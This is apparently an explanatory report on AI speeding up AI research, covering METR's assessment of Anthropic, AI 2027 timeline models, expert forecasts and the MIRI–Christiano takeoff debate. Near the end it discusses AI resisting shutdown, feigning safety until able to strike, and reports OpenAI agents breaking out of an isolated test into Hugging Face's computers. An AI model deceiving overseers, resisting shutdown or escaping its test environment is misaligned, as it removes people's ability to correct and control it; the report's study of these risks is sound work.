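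By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. Spending doesn't measure how much the AI helps them, but there are also signs of practical benefit. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that they had far more computing power too.

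### From lines of code to the speed of progress

Eight times as much code does not make a company's models improve eight times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much it does help. Kwa (2026) started with a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

*U* = *M*^β

Here *M* is the increase in code, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI, and *U* is the increase in each researcher's total output. If researchers spent half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code makes them about 2.8 times as productive, assuming AI helps with nothing else.

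The estimated productivity gain hardly depends on whether code can replace other kinds of work. If it mostly can't, researchers would have moved most of their time to other tasks, and AI would need to have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The time this freed would make them 2.75 times as productive. If code can replace other work very well, they would spend nearly all their time coding. A 4.2-fold increase in coding speed would then explain the extra code, and they would be about 3.1 times as productive.

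A more doubtful assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers, those who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long, which is the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the productivity gain to about 2.1-fold.

Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. METR (2026) therefore surveyed AI users about speed and value separately. Suppose a tool would take ten hours to write by hand but is worth only one hour of a researcher's time. If AI writes it in half an hour, the researcher works 20 times as fast on that task but creates only twice as much value as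 usual. After considering such problems, Kwa gives a central estimate that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

Researchers also need chips for experiments, so algorithmic progress speeds up by less than their productivity rises. Kwa uses a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace of research is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55. A 2.8-fold gain in productivity would then speed up research about 1.8-fold.

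The models' capabilities speed up even less than the algorithms do, because they also depend on how much computation goes into training, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. If better algorithms and more training computation had each supplied half of past progress, making algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code is therefore consistent with models that improve 40% faster.

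Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did the calculation in reverse. If models are improving twice as fast and training computation is growing at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3. If labour and chips matter equally in research, researchers' productivity must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. It probably had to rise further, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that it rose roughly tenfold.

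In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is weak confirmation because squaring magnifies any error in the starting estimate. If algorithms and training computation had contributed equally to past progress, a 1.3-fold speed-up in capabilities would imply that researchers were about 2.6 times as productive, and a threefold speed-up would imply that they were 25 times as productive, even before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

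### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic directly, rather than infer it from code and surveys, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and required the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

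METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. It did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself, but it had their scores and could place them on the same timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees got access.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
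|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the main analysis understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

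METR also relied on evidence it could not publish in reaching its overall judgement, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI's help models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

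The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. METR reported that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

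Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the research process, and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check that conclusion, even though it matters more for an intelligence explosion than the current pace does.

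Anthropic explained that the missing details could help other developers speed up. METR could state where it had relied on redacted evidence, but acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

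### Other explanations for the acceleration

A sceptic could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once but did not speed up. In 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a family of models that were larger than its earlier ones and scored much higher. Anyone who looked only at the public models could reasonably conclude that the underlying rate of progress had not changed.

The unreleased models make this less plausible, because their scores kept rising quickly afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the scores well. On that reading, Anthropic's progress has accelerated by less than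 a factor of two.

Anthropic may also have been catching up after a slow period, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. The lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers is consistent with this. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure, and the public data aren't enough to tell which is right. Anthropic's early models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that comparisons with other developers would understate its progress.

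Progress can speed up without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and found that three had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. A similar new method could have contributed to the speedup at Anthropic, and METR's attribution of that speedup to AI depends heavily on its unpublished evidence.

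The benchmarks may be misleading. Anthropic chooses the tests in its index, and its models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of them. A company could also improve quickly on tasks with clear answers and slowly on others, as in Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities.

Some readers will distrust any evidence of acceleration from a company that benefits from seeming powerful. This is a strong objection to staff polls and selected statistics, but a weaker one to METR's conclusion, because METR chose its own methods. Anthropic had also told the public in August that the speed-up was smaller than METR later found, which a company that only wanted to exaggerate would not have done.

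### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under the version in effect since July 2026, which Cotra summarises, the company meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

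METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's evidence on automated research in a review of the company's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because other evidence supported that conclusion. It thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

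The public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

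METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. This criticism is fair. When an estimate is so close to a threshold, which side it falls on depends mostly on noise, and the public needed to know how close it was.

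In early November, Anthropic said in its public offering filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks observed progress had already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate does not establish this, because its plausible range extends well below two and its baseline differs from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which could be higher.

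The policy applies equally to expected and observed acceleration, and a warning based on expectations leaves more time to prepare. But outsiders cannot check a company's private expectations.

### The unpublished data that would help most

Two of Cunningham's co-authors, writing for METR, say the most uncertain link in the feedback loop is how much an increase in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress. Their paper lists data for companies to release. To estimate that link, researchers would need to know how much computation successive models took to reach the same level of capability, along with the number of researchers and the chips available for experiments over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues had to use a staff survey to compare Anthropic's progress with their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. METR has now seen Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress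 but can't publish them.

Anthropic's objection that such details could help competitors is stronger for some data than for others. An account of which bottlenecks the company had overcome, and how, might well save a rival months. Publishing the yearly rate at which its training became more efficient would reveal much less and would still narrow the estimates of *r*.

Other useful data would reveal even less about methods. Kwa wants figures on how researchers divide their time between coding and other work, and a measure of code output that accounts for quality. If coding takes a much smaller share of their time than it used to, the other work is limiting them, and speeding up coding further will help little. The dates when employees first get each model would help researchers estimate Ord's generation time. METR recommends that surveys use larger samples and more detailed answer options.

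Chan and colleagues want governments to prioritize measuring AI's contribution to AI research, and OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Voluntary reports are hard to compare because each company chooses its own measures and can change them. Shared definitions would help, particularly a definition of what counts as completing a task without human assistance.

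OpenAI's experience in August shows why regulators would also need data on how companies use their chips. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power used for reinforcement-learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Someone who saw only Astra's figures would have greatly overestimated how much the restrictions slowed research.

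## Forecasts, expert surveys and scenarios

Data from inside AI companies cover progress up to now. People have to extrapolate trends, ask experts or write scenarios to estimate when AI systems will take over AI research and how soon superintelligence would follow. Forecasters have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, so their track record can be checked.

### Past predictions of human-level AI

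Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

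Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect predictions of human-level AI to be poor. Experts are most reliable on repeated tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, and the forecasters had never received that feedback. Progress that depends on new insights is also harder to predict than progress that depends on steady work. As an example, the two noted that mathematicians seldom try to guess when someone will solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

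Their best-known conclusion, that experts predict no better than anyone else, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on unexplained expert opinion, not whether an expert had made it, so Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, the groups differed:

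| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The correction does not show that the experts were right. AI Impacts lists two plausible sources of bias towards early dates: people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. It still considers such predictions fairly informative.

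A follow-up study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. The most widely read attempt at such a model was published alongside a work of fiction.

### How AI 2027 makes its forecast

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over research at a fictional company and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, and humanity survives in only one of them. Appendices set out the forecasts behind the dates.

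The first forecast is for a *superhuman coder*. A company has one when 5% of its computing power can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates the date in two ways. The simpler method extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubles every four and a half months, or faster, until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland put at ten years and Jurkovic at six weeks. The other method estimates when AI would master RE-Bench, then adds time for each remaining gap, such as handling very large programs or working without feedback.

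The second forecast covers the takeoff. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training then stops growing. For each later step, they estimated how long people would take to complete it without AI and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need for the next step | Median date |
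|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best person but faster | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than the best person | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every intellectual field | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

The step from the second milestone to the third would take 19 years at the human pace, about nine months at 25 times that pace, and less than one month at 250 times. If the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 by a constant percentage with each unit of work completed, the step takes about three and a half months, close to the four months in the table.

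The speed-ups are mostly judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster, but expected research to go only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. The figure of 25 relies largely on surveys that asked AI researchers about imaginary situations. The human working times are even less certain. The 80% range for the last step is 2.4 to a million years. For the date of superintelligence, the 80% range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The method lets readers see and replace each guess, but its answer is no more reliable than the guesses.

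The story also gave many readers a false impression of what its authors expected. After allowing for influences outside the models, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. A group of professional forecasters at FutureSearch said 2033. A scenario follows one course of events, and each added detail makes the whole less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled putting the chance of one such detail, the AI's exact goal, at perhaps 10% or 20%. Writing the events in order is still useful because it forces the authors to say who would do what at each stage.

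### The argument over the curve

The main published criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025). The physicist examined the code for the timelines forecast and objected most to its "superexponential" curve, to which the forecasters gave a probability of 40% to 45%. In this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

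That date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. Even an AI that could do only a nanosecond's work in 2025 would reach any finite threshold before then. The forecasters did not allow for any uncertainty in the 10%, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, but titotal replied that long projects need years of experience and leave fewer examples for AI to learn from.

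Other objections concerned the model's fit to past data. The model added a separate speed-up for AI's help with research, so even the curve labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI's help made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The forecasters had also fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but their simulation instead used dates they had chosen by judgement.

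titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030, when the other was at a few months. This is the strongest part of the critique, because no amount of care with the other inputs can make up for a choice of curve that the data do not settle.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted some of the mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them, but the two still disagreed with titotal on the main points. They thought a flawed model was worth publishing because others could see its reasoning and improve on it. One reader, in *The practical value of flawed models*, praised the critique and had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when running the code. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* also welcomes the substance of the critique, but objects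 that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

### The revised model

The forecasters replaced both models in December 2025. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was about five years later than in the original time-horizon model. New evidence explained little of the change. About two years of the difference came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and partly because of an error in its code. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the need for chips to run experiments added another, and the rest came from changes to other inputs.

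The forecast takeoff was also slower. Lifland put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three. In the median case, better research taste was no longer enough by itself to keep research accelerating, though it was in 38% of simulations.

The forecast still depends heavily on the choice of curve. Kokotajlo found that replacing his superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed his forecast for automated coding by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024, the exponential curve gave 2030. The new model therefore addresses several of titotal's complaints but not the main one. In mid-2026 the forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

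### How the forecast has fared

The time horizon has grown so quickly that the original curve looks better than its critics expected. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the plain exponential gives 2.2 hours by May 2026 and the superexponential gives 2.9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours that month for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. However, it is hard to distinguish a curve that becomes infinite from one that does not over so short a period.

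The original model's forecasts were less accurate when it included AI's help with research. According to titotal's calculation, Jurkovic's central settings with the superexponential curve would have put the horizon at six weeks by mid-2026. The forecasters later found that their code exaggerated the early speed-ups, which is consistent with this error.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that progress on benchmarks would slow within a year or two. It has not slowed so far, and METR's recent tests put the 50% horizon at about a working week.

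A superhuman coder by March 2027 looks unlikely, given how often OpenAI's agents still fail at tasks that take a few hours. People who answered a METR survey in early 2026 estimated that AI doubled the value of their work, and expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 by March 2027. In *AI 2027*, algorithms improve five times as fast by then, which would require an even larger rise in researchers' productivity. Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates than the survey's respondents, but METR's own staff, who know how often people overestimate AI's help, gave the lowest. Nobody can test the takeoff forecast yet, because it starts from a milestone that no company has announced reaching.

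### What panels of forecasters expect

Surveys do not depend on one small team's choice of model. The largest regular survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions).

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, a system had to outperform them on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, be on sale, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such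 AI existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Those years assume that the milestone arrives this century, so someone who gave the experts' median answers would put the chance of it at 20% by 2039 and only 40% by 2050. The medians are 24 and 21 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be very popular, though this could be a coincidence.

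A question that asks what a panel will agree on can be settled clearly, but its answers are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error involving a question framed this way.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts can be checked against outcomes, unlike earlier predictions, and they have mostly been too cautious. The table also includes a result that the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported from a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The coding forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

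| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? (asked in 2022) | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | It did in July 2025 |
| What will the best score be on a set of hard programming problems in 2026? (asked in late 2025) | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| What will the longest 80% time horizon be by the end of 2026? (asked in April–May 2026) | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

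The programming result was less dramatic than it looks, because GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems and earlier models had together already solved three. Still, the experts had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030.

These misses are a reason to expect the broad milestone somewhat earlier than the panel does, but a limited one, because a system can do very well at mathematics and programming and still not cover every occupation, as the milestone requires.

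Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) suggests that much of the disagreement is about AI's future capabilities rather than its current ones. In August 2026 the company polled its staff and US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models and how fast they improve, but they also chose to work at an AI company, so the bias that AI Impacts describes applies to them too.

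### Whether faster research would transform society

Few surveys have included direct questions about an intelligence explosion. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The pilot measured progress by *effective compute*, the computing power that older methods would need to match a newer model. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

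The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Assuming instead that AI beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench made little difference, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

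The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The experts' median probabilities for four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Even assuming a tenfold acceleration, the gap did not close. Experts generally took rapid acceleration to mean that AI could do almost any intellectual work, whereas superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects. With 18 participants, the exact medians mean little, but the reasons for the disagreement are informative.

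In September 2026, Chan and 21 co-authors judged that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and that people should also take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. Extending METR's trend in task length, they tentatively expected AI to manage projects lasting months by mid-2028. They gave no probability for an intelligence explosion, but called the path to one coherent and consistent with the evidence.

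Chan and colleagues base part of their case on the size of the workforce that automation would create. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. If an AI system needs 500,000 tokens for a day's research, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they still estimate at least two million, whereas leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

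They also calculated that, if past returns to research held and no bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months. They used a λ of 1.40, although duplicated work should keep it at 1 or below. With the same ratio of returns, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 37 months if it were 0.6. All three estimates are still very fast, but the timing is uncertain.

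Chan and colleagues were least sure about the bottlenecks. They found the evidence on chips mixed, and had no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the process and no data on which tasks would be hard to automate. They were surer of the need to prepare, because governments could not pass new rules quickly enough once an explosion had begun. They feared that dangers would arrive faster than defences, that people would lose control of AI systems, and that whoever controlled the best systems could escape the usual checks on power.

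Besides better data from companies, they wanted governments to consider limits on how fast capabilities may rise, develop ways to verify international agreements, and write emergency plans. Such measures would be useful even if an explosion were fairly unlikely. The joint statement shows that people from rival companies, universities and policy groups can agree on a position, but unlike a survey, it does not measure how many of their colleagues share it.

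In November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They called AI transformative, expected it to keep improving quickly, and took the automation of AI research seriously. But they did not assume that this automation would lead to superintelligence, partly because they saw a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. They recommended reforming institutions, and thought that making society more resilient was the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

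The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could delay the effects of even a superhuman AI, and they too want governments to prepare society to adapt. Kapoor and his co-authors have good grounds for saying that hospitals, factories and government departments must change how they work before AI can help them much.

Their argument is weaker inside an AI company. One firm can automate its own research without waiting for others to adopt the technology, and an AI system that escapes its test environment can do harm without an institution's cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that should have been isolated. Slow adoption could therefore delay most of AI's benefits but delay some of its dangers much less.

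## MIRI's prediction of a sudden takeoff and its critics

MIRI's forecast is much bleaker than those of the expert panels. Its leaders expect that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, it will kill everyone. Their case combines four claims:

- AI capability will jump at some point instead of climbing steadily.
- Goals that look safe in weaker systems will fail after the jump.
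- Developers will get no second try.
- Nobody should therefore build superintelligence with present methods.

People often accept or reject these claims as a package, but each needs different evidence.

### How the argument works

Soares, now MIRI's president, gave the jump its usual name, the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some team's AI would start to generalise far beyond its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. Recursive self-improvement is one way to cause a sharp left turn, but it could also happen without an intelligence explosion, just as humans far outperform chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

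Soares expects safety training to fail at that point. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues goals that people describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. After the turn, its skill at reasoning carries over to new situations but its acceptance of shutdown does not, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

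In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which MIRI publishes on its website, Yudkowsky explained why training might make an AI skilled without giving it the right goals. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it may not correct wrong goals, since an AI that has them may still behave well in every training situation. He and Soares both cite human evolution, building on the contraception example in MIRI's 2014 agenda. The difference between enjoying sex and wanting to spread one's genes mattered little until people were clever enough to invent contraception.

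The claim that developers get no second try is about the first AI that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but if this one killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Some problems may also appear late. For example, an AI will not pretend to be safe until it is clever enough to see the advantage. Yudkowsky guessed that if this problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after AIs have started pretending.

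Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Soares called it "silly" to seek provable safety guarantees. Both asked for far less than the near-certainty that MIRI wanted in 2014.

In September 2025 the two men presented their argument to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states no conditions, but a sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong limits the claim to superintelligence built in roughly present circumstances with something close to current techniques.

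### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

The most influential alternative came from Paul Christiano, one of the advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI's research. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas doubling takes 23 years at 3%, roughly the recent rate. World output would grow faster than ever before even in this scenario, which he called a "slow" takeoff.

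His main argument is that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. If a company could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker AI that transformed the world, and collected the profits. By the time anyone could build the more dangerous system, the weaker one would already have changed the economy and the balance of military power.

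The jump from chimpanzees to humans seems to contradict this. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the abilities that make humans useful, such as inventing tools or doing science. Qualities that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly.

Gradual progress can still be very fast, because each doubling can take less time than the last without a break in the curve. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compared such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where neighbouring points are always at nearly the same height but nobody would want to ski down. In Davidson's model, which Alexander was describing, AI went from 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI followed within another year.

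### The 2021 debate

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky's main objection was that small differences in design can make enormous differences in effect. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. He repeated his comparison with nuclear reactors, which behave quite differently just below and just above the critical point. He also argued that an AI would strike if it could hide all of its actions but wait if it could hide only 95% of them.

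He also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic statistics. People can already design a vaccine in a day and then wait for regulators, so designing one in an hour would change little. He expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

Christiano answered that if one system could improve itself from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and the earlier system would have got there first. He added that if an AI could come from nowhere and end the world, others should come from nowhere and earn $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky thought regulation would prevent such earnings. He also thought important inventions often start as odd prototypes at the edge of a field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did.

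Christiano's argument is strongest where many well-funded competitors are trying to improve the same thing, because they will already have made the easy improvements, while Yudkowsky's is strongest where a crucial idea lies outside the area of heavy investment. Both situations have occurred in the history of technology, so the dispute depends partly on which one AI research resembles.

The two debaters had trouble finding bets because Yudkowsky's theory allowed almost any course of events before the end. Soares acknowledged a similar problem, writing that people who were sceptical of the sharp left turn would probably remain so until it was too late. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence, or AI passing certain thresholds without a sharp turn, might change his own mind, but he could not specify the thresholds in advance. The table gives the clearest differences the debaters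 found.

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will coding assistants develop? | Smoothly, from a modest start | Neither stagnation nor a huge leap would surprise him | Steady improvement, and AI now writes most of Anthropic's code |
| Will investment reach trillions of dollars before the most dangerous AI? | Yes | Close to impossible on his model | Hundreds of billions a year and rising |
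| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 8% | At least 16% | It did |
| Will the world economy grow 10% in a year before a catastrophe? | Very likely | Possible, but not what he expects | Not so far |

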